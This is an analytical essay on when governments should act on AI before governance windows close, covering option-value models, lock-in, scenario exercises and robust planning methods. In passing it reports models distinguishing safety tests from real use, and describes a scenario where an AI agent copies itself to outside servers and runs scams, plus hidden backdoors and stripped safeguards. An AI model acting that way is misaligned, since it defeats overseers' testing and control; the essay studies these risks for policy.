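MacAskill responds to the historical record by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles. All past regimes depended on mortal rulers and fallible officials, so their collapse can't show what would happen once AI replaced both. This is a fair reply, but it also means that history offers little direct support for his claim, and readers have to judge it almost entirely on whether the proposed mechanisms would work.

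### A lasting dictatorship and a lasting standard

Even if AI could preserve a dictatorship for a million years, today's technical standards might not last. An AI-enforced constitution would survive because somebody powerful wanted to keep it and could punish anyone who tried to change it, but few people care that much about a file format or a compute threshold.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress make permanent political institutions more plausible, but such progress would probably make many technical standards easier to abandon, because AI agents reduce switching costs. It would also make compute thresholds obsolete sooner.

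Barnett wants governments to require the next generation of AI chips to report their location securely, with no way to turn the feature off. If manufacturers leave it out, every chip they sell adds to the stock that governments can't easily track, and a later standard won't change those chips. Most of them will eventually wear out, but the difficulty of tracking them could last through the years when restraint would matter most.

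Some ordinary governance decisions could also contribute to permanent power through the series of small extensions MacAskill describes. They include who commands military and police AI, who may inspect the goals developers have trained into it, and who gets the strongest models first. In the secret American review process, officials have already decided which organisations get early access. For someone worried about AI-enforced institutions, that process deserves much more attention than whether California's threshold is 10²⁵ or 10²⁶.

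## Acting before an unknown closing date

A government that expects a governance window to close, but doesn't know when, has to decide how long to wait before making a rule. Waiting usually leads to a better rule but risks missing the window, while acting early can lock in a poor one. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". It is a form of Collingridge's dilemma, sharper for AI because the systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly.

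### The value of keeping an option

Economists faced the same problem in environmental policy. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible decision has an easily overlooked drawback, because it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. The value of that chance is called option value, or quasi-option value in environmental economics.

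OECD's *Quasi-option value* illustrates the value of waiting with a forest that a government could preserve or turn into farmland. Farming brings a known income, but nobody yet knows what the forest is worth, and felling it is permanent. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be valuable and 60 if it doesn't. Keeping it for now and farming it later is worth 140 either way. If the odds are even, committing to preserve it for good is worth 190 on average. A government that waits to find out can preserve a valuable forest and farm a poor one, which is worth (320 + 140)/2 = 230 on average. If it overlooked the option to wait, it would approve felling the forest today for anything above 190, when the right threshold is 230.

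Waiting has option value only if the outcome is uncertain, the decision is hard to reverse and decision-makers can learn something during the delay. That value is not always large. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited in the OECD chapter, option value justified some additional conservation but mattered much less than properly valuing the forests' ordinary benefits.

A decision to regulate can be irreversible in two ways, as Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, points out. Firms can't recover the money they spend on complying, which favours waiting. Society can't undo some of the damage that a rule would have prevented, which favours acting now. In Pindyck's basic model, a permanent cut in emissions has a cost that nobody can recover. Uncertainty about future harm then raises the level of harm that justifies acting by a factor of

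γ/(γ − 1),

where γ depends on the discount rate and on how the harm changes over time. For example, if the discount rate is 4% and the harm has no trend but a volatility of 20% a year, γ is 2. The government should then wait until the harm is twice what an ordinary cost-benefit test would require. But Pindyck also reports a result by the economist Charles Kolstad, who found that uncertainty can push the best policy in either direction when the costs of policy are sunk and pollution is permanent. Option value alone therefore doesn't settle whether to wait.

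Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2004), in *The value of waiting in lawmaking*, apply the idea to legislation, treating a new law as an investment whose costs legislators can't recover if it fails. They also allow for the possibility that people learn from a law only once it is in force, which favours acting sooner.

In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses option value to argue against passing AI bills early. He writes that regulators can hold their authority in reserve until they know which problems need solving. He also points out that waiting doesn't leave AI unregulated, since there are already more than 500 relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents, as well as consumer protection and discrimination law. But his argument assumes that regulators will still be able to act when they want to. They can use consumer protection law against a misleading chatbot next year as well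 as today, but they can't use it to locate chips that a manufacturer has already sold to unknown buyers.

Obidzinski and Deffains (2006) show in *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* that lawmakers gain more by waiting when a legal rule is more precise, because precise rules go out of date sooner. Legislators could therefore act early by imposing a general duty to report dangerous models, then set the exact compute threshold later. However, a vague rule leaves companies and courts to fill in the details, and their choices can also become entrenched.

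### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

The same mathematics can support early regulation if the irreversible step is using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy where each of many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back.

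Let p be the believed probability that a disaster will come, and a the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming. Each year without a disaster is good news, so p falls:

dp/dt = −ap(1 − p).

If η is the chance that a sector gets stuck, the sector should switch once

this year's gain > p × a × η × the discounted loss from being stuck.

In the paper's example, p starts at 20%, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half the sectors using the technology would get stuck with it. Twenty years without a disaster would reduce p to about 8%. The damage in each sector ranges from one to five times its output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

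The result that a better technology spreads more slowly holds when its potential damage is large. A more capable technology does more damage when misused, and when future growth is high, a short delay loses only a small part of the total benefit. When damage is small compared with output, faster improvement speeds up adoption.

Firms adopt too soon in this model because other people bear part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ by sector, or a "regulatory sandbox" that allows low-risk uses at once and bars the riskiest until a set date. Either policy has to be in place before firms adopt the technology, so option value is a reason to regulate early in this model, while for Rinehart it is a reason to wait. Acemoglu and Lensman disagree with Rinehart about whether the law or the adoption is harder to undo.

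The figure of 40 to 60 years is not a recommendation for AI. The two economists stress that the parameters are very uncertain. They also leave out competition between countries and assume that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Bengio and colleagues put the number of weekly users at 700 million or more by early 2026, so much of the adoption has already happened. A government could still apply the model's results to uses that haven't spread, such as AI control of critical infrastructure.

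In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology that people can learn about both by using it and by waiting. The regulator in the model doesn't know how a firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. The policy with the best guaranteed result is a cap on how far the firm may scale up the technology, which the regulator raises or holds steady as evidence arrives. If the number of possible scales is finite, this is also the only such policy that the regulator would never have reason to abandon later. Limiting scale now keeps open the option of stopping later. The theorem favours limits that officials can adjust, but it doesn't specify where to set the first one, and it assumes that they can enforce it.

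### A simple model of a closing window

In all these models the government remains able to regulate. The following model, an illustration with invented numbers, drops that assumption. A government can make one rule and never revise it. If it makes the rule after t years, the rule's quality is

q(t) = 0.8 − 0.4e^(−0.5t).

A rule made today has a quality of 0.4. Quality rises towards 0.8 as the government learns, and the remaining gap halves about every 1.4 years.

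The window closes at a constant hazard rate λ, the chance per unit of time that it closes, given that it is still open. The probability that it is open after t years is e^(−λt). Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses the same formula for the risk of an AI catastrophe. A hazard rate of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability that the window closes within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

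If a rule is worth nothing once the window has closed, a plan to act after t years has an expected quality of

V(t) = e^(−λt)(0.8 − 0.4e^(−0.5t)).

The best time is where the slope of V is zero:

0.2e^(−0.5t) = λ(0.8 − 0.4e^(−0.5t)).

The left side is what the government gains per year by learning more, and the right side is what it loses per year through the risk of closure. Solving for t gives

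t* = 2 ln[(1 + 2λ)/(4λ)].

| Hazard rate per year | Best wait | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.1 years | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 years | 0.54 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 years | 0.42 |
| 0.5 or more | None | 0.40 |

Quality starts at 0.4 and initially rises by 0.2 a year, or 50%. If the hazard rate of the window closing is at least 0.5 a year, even a short wait lowers expected quality. At a hazard rate of 0.3, waiting barely helps. At 0.02, a government that acts immediately gives up more than 40% of the quality it could have expected by waiting.

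### What cheap revision changes

The government in this model has to wait because it gets only one attempt. Suppose instead that it makes a rule today and can replace it once while the window is open. Replacement costs c, measured in the same units as quality. If the window closes first, the original rule stays. A plan to revise after t years is then worth

0.4 + e^(−λt)(q(t) − c − 0.4).

If the government can revise a rule without penalty, acting now always beats waiting, because it can adopt the better rule later and still has the first one if it can't. At a hazard rate of 0.1, acting now and revising at the best time is worth 0.63, compared with 0.54 for waiting the best length of time before acting.

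Acting now can still be better when revising the rule later causes some loss. At a hazard rate of 0.1, it is better as long as the loss from revising is less than about 0.15, which is more than a third of the first rule's value. This limit rises as the window closes faster, from about 0.05 at a hazard rate of 0.02 to about 0.28 at a rate of 0.3.

This calculation favours early rules in two ways. It assumes that a hasty rule is better than none, when some rules do more harm than good. It also treats the cost of revising a rule as constant, although that cost usually rises as companies and auditors adapt to the rule.

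### Whether waiting teaches anything

The model's learning curve is as much a guess as its hazard rate. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), a textbook that discusses climate policy, states that waiting can be best when people learn fast and the climate changes slowly, but that acting early is worth more when learning is slow and a tipping point may come soon.

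Learning about AI may be slow. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish safety tests from real use, so an extra year of testing may reveal less than it once did. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that clear evidence about complex systems may arrive only after intervention has become harder. It also argues that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burden of early safeguards often just adds up. This is plausible for systems with strong feedback loops, such as automated trading, but doesn't apply to every AI product.

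Governments and companies may also have to devote resources to gaining the knowledge they hope to get by waiting. Gan models an AI company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a limit and also meet a deadline, because a rival would overtake it if it fell more than a year behind. Without safety research, its final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. That would take about 17 of the company's 30 months, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety and safety research were as productive as Gan assumes. The company can therefore meet both requirements only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and the regulator has to write the rules before anyone knows whether it is.

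Gan takes the danger and productivity figures from judgements by the AI Futures Project, not from measurements. But the model shows why a pause in which nobody does the research could use up the available time without people learning much.

### When nobody knows the hazard rate

A government is unlikely to know how fast its window is closing. Return to the single, permanent rule, and suppose the hazard rate is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.3. The probability that the window is open after five years is

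½(e^(−0.1) + e^(−1.5)) = ½(0.90 + 0.22) ≈ 0.56.

If the government sees that the window is still open, it should become more confident that the slow rate is correct. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast rate falls from 50% to

0.22/(0.90 + 0.22) ≈ 20%.

The expected hazard rate then falls too, from 0.16 at the start to about 0.08.

The best plan in this case is to wait about 1.8 years, a little longer than the 1.4 years the government would choose using the average rate of 0.16, but much shorter than the 5.1 years that would be best under the slow rate. If the government knew the true rate at the start, its expected quality would rise from 0.49 to 0.56, so early research into how quickly a window is closing is worth funding. Planners who don't want to assign odds to the two rates can compare the regret of each waiting time instead.

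The fact that a window is still open is reassuring only if the hazard rate, the chance that an open window closes in a given year, stays constant. If that rate rises, for example because AI systems become more capable, a window could stay open for years and then close quickly.

### Windows that close unseen

A government can't plan to learn before it acts unless it can tell whether it still has time to act. Barnett lists ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI but finds no clear markers of a point of no return, so governments may recognize one only after passing it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. Developers don't know what a model will be able to do before they train it, and researchers have no reliable way to measure whether a model could help build a catastrophically dangerous successor.

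In the two-rate example, a government that couldn't tell whether the window was still open would still give the fast rate a 50% chance after five years. There would also be a 44% chance that it was working on a rule that could no longer succeed. It might keep trying to prevent a dangerous model that already existed when it should be preparing to contain it.

Barnett concludes that governments should act early, but being unable to see the window doesn't by itself justify this for every rule. In the model, the best time to act is the same whether or not the government can see the window, because a rule only has value if the window is open. With a known hazard rate of 0.02, the government should still wait 5.1 years. The case for acting early also depends on a high hazard rate or a low cost of acting.

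Several of Barnett's proposals have fairly little downside, because they keep options open without settling the final rule. Governments could use export controls on chipmaking equipment to keep production in a few places. They could also pay for research on chip monitoring that even a hostile state couldn't defeat, require developers to report dangerous capabilities, and protect employees who reveal them. The export controls would lower the hazard rate, and the reporting duties would help governments learn faster. In the simple model, cutting the hazard rate from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the expected quality with the best timing from 0.42 to 0.54.

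### The policy myopia model

Some researchers have tried to calculate when a point of no return will arrive. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models institutions that concentrate on visible crises and delegate more and more decisions to AI. As they do so, their staff lose the ability to question what the AI recommends. If C is this human capacity and D the share of decisions delegated, then

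Cₜ₊₁ = Cₜ(1 − δD − α),

where δ is the yearly loss from delegation and α the loss when people don't use their skills (α drops out in years when they do). Below some threshold, rebuilding the capacity costs more than institutions are willing to pay.

| Assumption | δ | α | Years until the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow erosion | 0.03 | 0.02 | 40–50 |
| Baseline | 0.08 | 0.09 | 15–20 |
| Fast erosion | 0.15 | 0.15 | 8–12 |

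A model like this can show how small yearly losses compound and which assumptions affect the date most. It can also help compare remedies. In Sahoo's model, procedures for challenging AI decisions delay the threshold by a few years, while separately funded institutions for long-term planning delay it by about two decades.

Sahoo's model can't show that a real threshold exists, because it assumes one. Sahoo treats the threshold's appearance in all three cases as a sign of robustness, but any quantity that keeps shrinking by a fixed percentage will eventually fall below any positive threshold. With complete delegation and unused skills, the baseline loss is 17% a year. Capacity then falls below 10% of its starting level after about 12 years and below 5% after about 16, so the crossing date also depends on where the modeller sets the threshold.

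The loss rates come from studies of other subjects, including outsourcing, prison privatisation and memory. The only historical test uses the American federal budget, where Sahoo finds that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. AI didn't cause that fall, and lower spending doesn't necessarily mean a loss of ability. The paper also gives the 2007 figure as about 86% of all federal spending, which can't be right, since the government spent about $2.7 trillion that year. Sahoo acknowledges that the calibration is rough, that the paper relies on one case, and that the model leaves out sudden political change. The dates are best read as consequences of the chosen loss rates, not as forecasts.

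### Separate clocks

A single closing date for "AI governance" would be misleading even if somebody could estimate it, because different choices close for different reasons.

How soon a technical standard locks in depends on how quickly people adopt it. A popular protocol can gain a large lead within a year, and in Arthur's model nobody could forecast the date of lock-in to within a factor of two, even with perfect knowledge of the market. A good converter between standards can sometimes reopen the choice. For a law, the timing depends on elections and on what companies spend to comply. Legislators can reopen a law too, as the EU did in 2026, though it takes more votes as more people come to depend on the existing text.

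Control over hardware has at least two deadlines. Barnett considers new chips much easier to track than chips already sold, so governments could lose track of the existing stock and still be able to control future production. With political power, a group that controls an AI-run army might never have to let others decide again, and there is no past case from which to estimate a hazard rate.

A plan is more urgent when it needs more windows to be open at once. Suppose four windows close independently, each with a hazard rate of 0.1 per year. After five years, each has a 61% chance of being open, but the chance that all four are open is only e^(−2), or about 14%. The chance that at least one is open is about 98%. An international halt to AI training is close to the case where all four must be open, because it needs trackable chips, an effective compute limit and willing governments at the same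 time. A country that would be satisfied with any of several safeguards is closer to the case where one open window is enough, so it can wait longer. These figures probably exaggerate the difference, because real windows don't close independently. For example, a war between the United States and China could close several together.

Governments can time each part of a policy separately. A requirement for new chips to report their location has to come before the chips are sold. The exact compute threshold can wait for better evidence or start as a rough figure, provided officials can change it easily.

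## How scenario exercises have treated the closing window

To calculate the best time to act, a government needs an estimate of how fast its window is closing, which it rarely has. Many planners therefore write scenarios, a few contrasting accounts of the future for testing a policy. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) recommends them for deep uncertainty, where people don't even know the range of possible outcomes.

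A set of scenarios could help officials decide when to act by showing what they can still do at each date and what they lose by waiting. Four recent AI scenario exercises include many lost options, but none varies the date at which an option disappears.

### How people build scenarios

- Two-axis grid. Organisers choose the two uncertainties they consider most important, give each two extremes, and describe the four combinations.
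- Morphological analysis. They list more factors, combine every outcome of each with every outcome of the others, and strike out the combinations that make no sense.
- Delphi. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the replies, and answer again. The classic version aims for a consensus or a forecast. A variant called Policy Delphi looks for disagreements and the reasons behind them.
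- Backcasting. Participants start from a future state and work back to the steps that would have to come before it.
- Role play. Teams act as governments or companies and respond to one another over several turns. Facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a game about competition to build advanced AI, had run it 43 times by 2024.

The Centre for Future Generations used morphological analysis with nine yes-or-no factors, which give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. That is too many to write up as separate stories, so most of the work is discarding combinations. The Centre explained four of its exclusions, which together leave 210. One of them rules out an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can already speed up AI research, because the Centre doubts that governments would otherwise make AI a top security priority. It then grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines.

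Timing affects a grid or a morphological analysis only if the organisers make it a factor. None of the four exercises used role play, where timing can come up unprompted because one team's move may remove an option that another team was saving for later.

### Four exercises

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, which argues elsewhere that the window for AI governance is narrowing. The scenarios cover a plateau in AI progress, dominance by a few American companies, diplomacy after an accident, an arms race and a rapid take-off. They run to 2029 or 2032 and have alternative endings. They use nine factors, including whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast and whether at least 20 countries and regions have agreed binding limits on powerful models. Twenty experts from outside the AI industry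 commented on drafts.

The British scenarios stop at 2030. For the original 2023 set, more than 70 experts helped analysts combine the extremes of five uncertainties in 32 ways. The analysts removed the implausible combinations, and the experts voted for the final five from the remaining 13. For the 2026 update, the Government Office for Science consulted 13 government bodies and 16 named outside experts. It made job losses a separate uncertainty from AI adoption, which brought the total to six, and scored each from 1 to 5. The new set again describes five of the 15,625 possible combinations.

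Most of the new scenarios have a clear predecessor, but the office changed several of them considerably. Open Frontier, in which many countries and companies have powerful AI, now assumes a slowdown in progress, so its capability score fell from 3 to 1, though even a score of 1 now means systems much better than those of 2026. To better balance risks and opportunities, the office merged two scenarios about dangerous AI into one, called Take-Off, and added Augmented Growth, in which most people keep their jobs and AI becomes safer.

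*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi on European AI governance. Of the 203 experts invited in spring 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds and only 12 answered both. The second questionnaire also described the first round's results only in general terms, so the study collected opinions more than it refined them. Of 22 respondents, 18 thought AI would probably develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Only six expected strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, though 18 of the 21 who rated the idea wanted them. The panel put enforcement staff and money first among the things that would keep European rules up to date, followed by powers to amend the rules through secondary legislation.

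CEPS, another Brussels think tank, looked furthest ahead. Aires Gomes, Crichton-Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Building a European AI Ecosystem of Excellence*, describe a two-day workshop in which 21 experts imagined Europe in 2045. They worked with four either-or questions:

- Do countries coordinate their AI rules?
- Do companies or governments lead research?
- Does AI progress speed up or level off?
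- Does AI replace workers or assist them?

The experts sketched eight partial scenarios and voted on which belonged together. They mostly linked company-led research with fast progress and job losses, and government-led research with slower progress that helps workers. The organisers then built a full scenario around each combination and asked which policies would serve Europe best in it. Participants disagreed about whether governments in the fast-progress scenario could redistribute income quickly enough. Some thought they could, as with the New Deal, while others expected elections and old institutions to slow them down.

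### Closing as an event in the story

| | Is closing a variable? | Does it compare early and late closing? | Can institutions change? | Is there a case without lock-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues | No, but options close in several stories | No | Yes, year by year | Almost, in one ending |
| Government Office for Science | No | No | Yes, but without new British policy | No deliberate one |
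| Ojanen and colleagues | No, though one comment raised it | No | Yes, several questions concern this | It has no scenarios |
| Aires Gomes and colleagues | No | No | Yes, through backcasting | No deliberate one |

In one of Özcan and colleagues' endings, Decentralised Mayhem, an American company releases a powerful model in late 2027 for anyone to download, with safeguards against misuse. By December a research group has removed the safeguards, and hackers use the altered copies to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open release of such models, but nobody can recall the copies already released. In another ending, Silicon Blackmail, three American companies threaten to withdraw services that Europe depends on, and the EU weakens its planned data rules. By 2029 this balance of power is entrenched.

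Both endings correspond to pathways on Barnett's list: the release of a dangerous model and society's growing dependence on AI. But the scenarios vary only whether these things happen, not when. A reader therefore can't compare a breach in 2027 with the same breach in 2030 to see how much three more years of preparation would have helped. The paired endings would suit this comparison well, because each pair shares one history until it splits.

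One of the British uncertainties includes how long the leading developers' advantages will last, which is close to a question about lock-in. But the scoring scale measures only how concentrated, open and affordable AI is in 2030. Two futures could get the same score even if governments could still break up the concentration in one but not in the other.

The Department of Health and Social Care came closer when it adapted three of the British scenarios for its own planning. It asked whether wider use of AI in the health system would build Britain's own capability or lock the system into suppliers' platforms. This made lock-in an explicit factor, but the department still didn't say when it might happen. It also assumed that AI would be highly capable and left out the two slower scenarios, so it can't compare lock-in under faster and slower progress.

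In the Delphi study, one participant raised a version of Collingridge's dilemma, warning that the market may settle into an unsafe state if governments wait. The study did not pursue this in its questions. The CEPS participants described something similar as "sleepwalking", in which automation advances so gradually that politicians stop paying attention until its effects are entrenched. They did not say when the effects would become entrenched.

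### What a fixed end year hides

The choice of end year can decide whether a window appears open or closed. If a window has a constant hazard rate of 0.1 a year from the end of 2026, the chance that it has closed is 33% by the end of 2030 and 85% by the end of 2045. Planners considering the same risk would mostly see an open window if they looked only at 2030 and a closed one if they looked only at 2045.

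A description of 2045 also looks much the same whether an option disappeared in 2028 or in 2044. Year-by-year stories like Özcan and colleagues' avoid this problem, but they stop too early to show whether an arrangement lasts. In the Licensed Utopia ending, governments sign a treaty that limits how capable AI models may be and agree to review the limit every year. They raise it in September 2032, but the story ends a few months later, and one successful review is weak evidence that the treaty would stay flexible.

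The Government Office for Science adds a short outlook to 2040 to each scenario. In the outlook for Slow Burn, its least disruptive scenario, it notes that slow progress before 2030 could either give institutions time to prepare for a later breakthrough or leave them unprepared for it. This is the closest any of the exercises comes to considering that the window might close late.

End years can also go out of date quickly. In Take-Off, the fastest British scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029. Five months after the office published it, the AI Futures Project's forecasters thought AI might well reach a similar level before 2028. If it does, AI will have advanced faster than in any of the British scenarios.

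### Institutions inside the scenarios

The British scenarios exclude any new policy by the UK government, so that departments can test their own proposals against them. This is sensible, but a department can find out whether a policy would work in a 2030 scenario without learning whether the government could still introduce it by then. The guidance partly makes up for this by telling teams to decide what to monitor to know which future is approaching, and to use backcasting to put the steps towards a preferred future in order.

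Institutions change much more in Özcan and colleagues' diplomacy scenario. In late 2027, a company discovers that its AI agent has copied itself to outside servers and is running scams. Within weeks, the accident puts AI safety at the top of diplomatic agendas and reopens choices that had seemed politically impossible. Governments discuss a new monitoring agency for years, and in Licensed Utopia they finally give the job to the International Atomic Energy Agency because there is too little time to build a new body. This fits Wilkinson and colleagues' finding that crises mostly work through existing institutions.

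In the slower CEPS future, the AI Act is still the cornerstone of European AI regulation in 2045. That is plausible, since Freitas-Groff found that laws survive a long time, but a law's content can change while its name stays the same. The Commission proposed amending the Act in November 2025, the same month CEPS published the exercise.

An ending called A Bright Winter comes closest to a future without lock-in. AI progress stalls, small models that anyone can adapt spread widely, and by 2029 most people treat AI as an ordinary tool. Even so, companies with an entrenched market share survive the crash best. And because AI advances slowly in this ending, readers can't tell whether well-designed institutions would have kept choices open under faster progress.

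Licensed Utopia combines fast progress with rules that governments can revise, but a few licensed companies dominate the market. A better test would be a scenario in which AI advances quickly and little becomes entrenched, perhaps because AI agents make switching between systems easy. Without such a scenario, planners may conclude that rapid progress always closes the window for change.

### Who chooses the futures

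Organisers can influence an exercise's conclusions by choosing which scenarios to include, before anyone discusses policy. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because it thought misuse mattered more to policymakers and wanted to keep the set small. That is reasonable for emergency planning, but an official considering a ban on such models can't use the set to see what would be lost by banning them if they turned out to be fairly safe.

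At CEPS, the organisers decided how to combine the experts' two main links with global coordination. They gave the gentler future fragmented rules and the disruptive one coordinated rules, because the more obvious pairing would have produced a plain utopia and a plain dystopia. This made the futures more interesting to discuss, but they no longer show which combinations the experts thought most likely.

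Only three of the 29 participants in the Delphi study worked in industry, and Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The Government Office for Science reports that officials have used its scenarios widely and regularly ask for them. This shows that officials want the scenarios, but it doesn't show that the scenarios improve decisions. None of the four exercises compared decisions made with and without scenarios. Supporters of the method often cite the oil company Shell, whose planners had described an oil shock before the one in 1973, but one success can't show how often scenarios help.

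Experiments on scenario planning have given mixed results. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that it made people less likely to be swayed by how a problem was worded. But in his 2005 book on expert political judgement, Philip Tetlock reported that when experts worked through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, they raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the probabilities added up to more than 100%.

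Adding detail to a story tends to make it more convincing, but also makes it less likely. If each of a story's ten steps has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of happening. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group gave a typical estimate of 0.14% for a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% for both such a break and a Soviet invasion of Poland, though two events together can't be more likely than either one alone.

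Readers could make the same mistake with a dated story about a closing window. Özcan and colleagues' account of the 2027 accident includes hidden backdoors, a user who wants quick cryptocurrency profits, and scams that bring in about $140,000. These details can make a 2027 deadline feel real, although each one makes the full story less probable.

Role play has some of the best experimental support, at least for predicting what people in a conflict will do. Kesten Green gave disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts to different groups. Students who acted out the parts reached the actual decision 62% of the time, compared with 32% for experts in game theory and 28% for guessing. Governance windows often depend on how rival governments and companies react to one another, so role play might reveal things that a panel of experts would miss. But Green's conflicts were narrower than a global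 contest over AI, and the players chose from a short list of outcomes.

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are not forecasts, which is a good answer to anyone who complains that one didn't come true. The Government Office for Science treats likelihoods as outside its scope and expects the real future to mix elements of all five of its scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations considered giving probabilities but decided against it so that readers would take each future seriously.

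It is a weaker reason for ignoring likelihood altogether. Organisers already judge likelihood when they discard futures as implausible, as the British analysts did with 19 of their 32 combinations. A government choosing between acting now and acting in three years also needs either some idea of how likely the window is to close early or a plan that doesn't depend on knowing this. Organisers could help with such a plan without giving odds. They could write each future twice, with the same option disappearing in 2028 in one version and 2035 in the other, and ask which policies succeed in both.

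## Planning methods for an uncertain closing date

A government that finds a policy good enough for both an early and a late closing doesn't have to guess the date. Water managers and climate economists have developed ways to look for such policies, because they also make expensive, long-lasting choices without agreed probabilities. In robust decision making, analysts test a plan against many possible futures to find where it fails. In dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners put possible actions in order and decide in advance what would make them move from one to the next.

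### Robust decision making

Most quantitative policy advice starts with a forecast and then looks for the policy that suits it. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, argue that under deep uncertainty this leads to gridlock, because people fight over the forecast, or to overconfidence in a plan that fails when the forecast is wrong. Their method, developed at the American research organisation RAND, runs the analysis backwards. It starts with a plan and looks for the conditions that would make it fail:

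1. Officials and the people affected agree on the goals, the available policies and the uncertain factors.
2. Analysts run a computer model of each policy hundreds or thousands of times, each time with a different combination of assumptions.
3. They search the results for what the failures have in common. The aim is a short list of conditions that covers most of the failures and few of the successes.
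4. Officials weigh the effort of fixing each weakness against the benefit. They then choose a policy, or go back to the first step with a revised one.

With this method, analysts test a policy first and use the results to choose which futures to describe, whereas the organisers of the AI scenario exercises chose the futures before anyone tested a policy. *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios* demonstrates this with pollution control, where each cluster of cases in which a policy fails can become a short scenario.

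The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in Southern California, used the method in 2007 to test a plan it had written two years earlier. The plan relied on 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested it under 200 combinations of assumptions. In about 120 of them, total costs exceeded the agency's best estimate by at least 20%. These failures shared three conditions, each of which did little harm alone: rainfall dropped by at least 10%, the amount of rain soaking into the aquifers dropped by at least 3%, and climate change reduced water imports more than expected.

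The agency then asked which actions it had to take immediately and which it could put off. If it kept the same early actions but checked the gap between supply and demand every five years, and responded when the gap passed a set size, the number of high-cost cases fell from about 120 to about 30. Some extra recycling and storage of surplus water at the start reduced the number to 25, and the agency chose this version. Making every improvement at once would have removed almost all the high-cost cases without any monitoring, but would have been harder to carry out.

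Most of the gain therefore came from being ready to change course. However, this was a gain in a model that assumed the agency would act whenever the gap required it. The figures are also counts of cases, not probabilities. The agency had high costs in 12.5% of the 200 cases, but its actual chance of high costs is unknown because nobody knows how likely each case is.

Lempert and colleagues' other example depended on what future legislators would do. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial property against terrorism, and Congress created a federal guarantee to bring them back. In 2007 it had to decide whether to renew the guarantee. RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that the effect on taxpayers depended most on the likelihood of an attack with losses above $40 billion and the share of uninsured losses that a future Congress would pay. The Treasury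 and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay none of those losses, so they expected the guarantee to lose money. On almost any other assumption it saved money, and Congress renewed it. Plans for AI rules also depend on later legislators, since somebody has to carry out the reviews that a law requires.

RAND has also applied the method to AI. In *Managing AI's Economic Future*, Sytsma (2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of futures. All the best-performing packages strongly encouraged what Sytsma calls vertical automation, or improvements to work that machines already do. The best policy on replacing people in new tasks depended on how hard those tasks were to automate and how quickly automation would spread anyway. The main uncertainties Sytsma lists are economic ones like these, and they don't include a date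 after which a government could no longer change its incentives.

### Adaptive pathways

Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues published the planning method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways in 2013. It grew out of a problem in the Netherlands, where officials had to update every plan built on the old climate scenarios when the national weather institute issued new ones in 2006.

Planners first work out a policy's expiry point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its goal. A sea wall, for example, might be high enough until the sea has risen by one metre. They then use scenarios to estimate when that will happen, perhaps 2070 if the sea rises quickly and 2110 if it rises slowly. New climate forecasts change the estimated dates but not the one-metre limit.

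Planners next list what they could switch to at each expiry point and what each switch would cost. They draw the options as a metro map on which travel is one-way, with policies as lines and possible switches as interchange stations. A line with no interchanges ahead is a lock-in. Planners then choose early actions that keep good routes open, and signposts, which are observable indicators they use to decide when to change course.

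A compute threshold might reach its expiry point, whatever the year, when one in five of the models that pass some test of dangerous ability took less computing than the threshold. American legislators would then have at least two options. They could lower the number to Europe's 10²⁵, which would work for perhaps two more years. Or they could switch to tests of what models can do, which should last longer, but a government has to fund their development while the old threshold still works.

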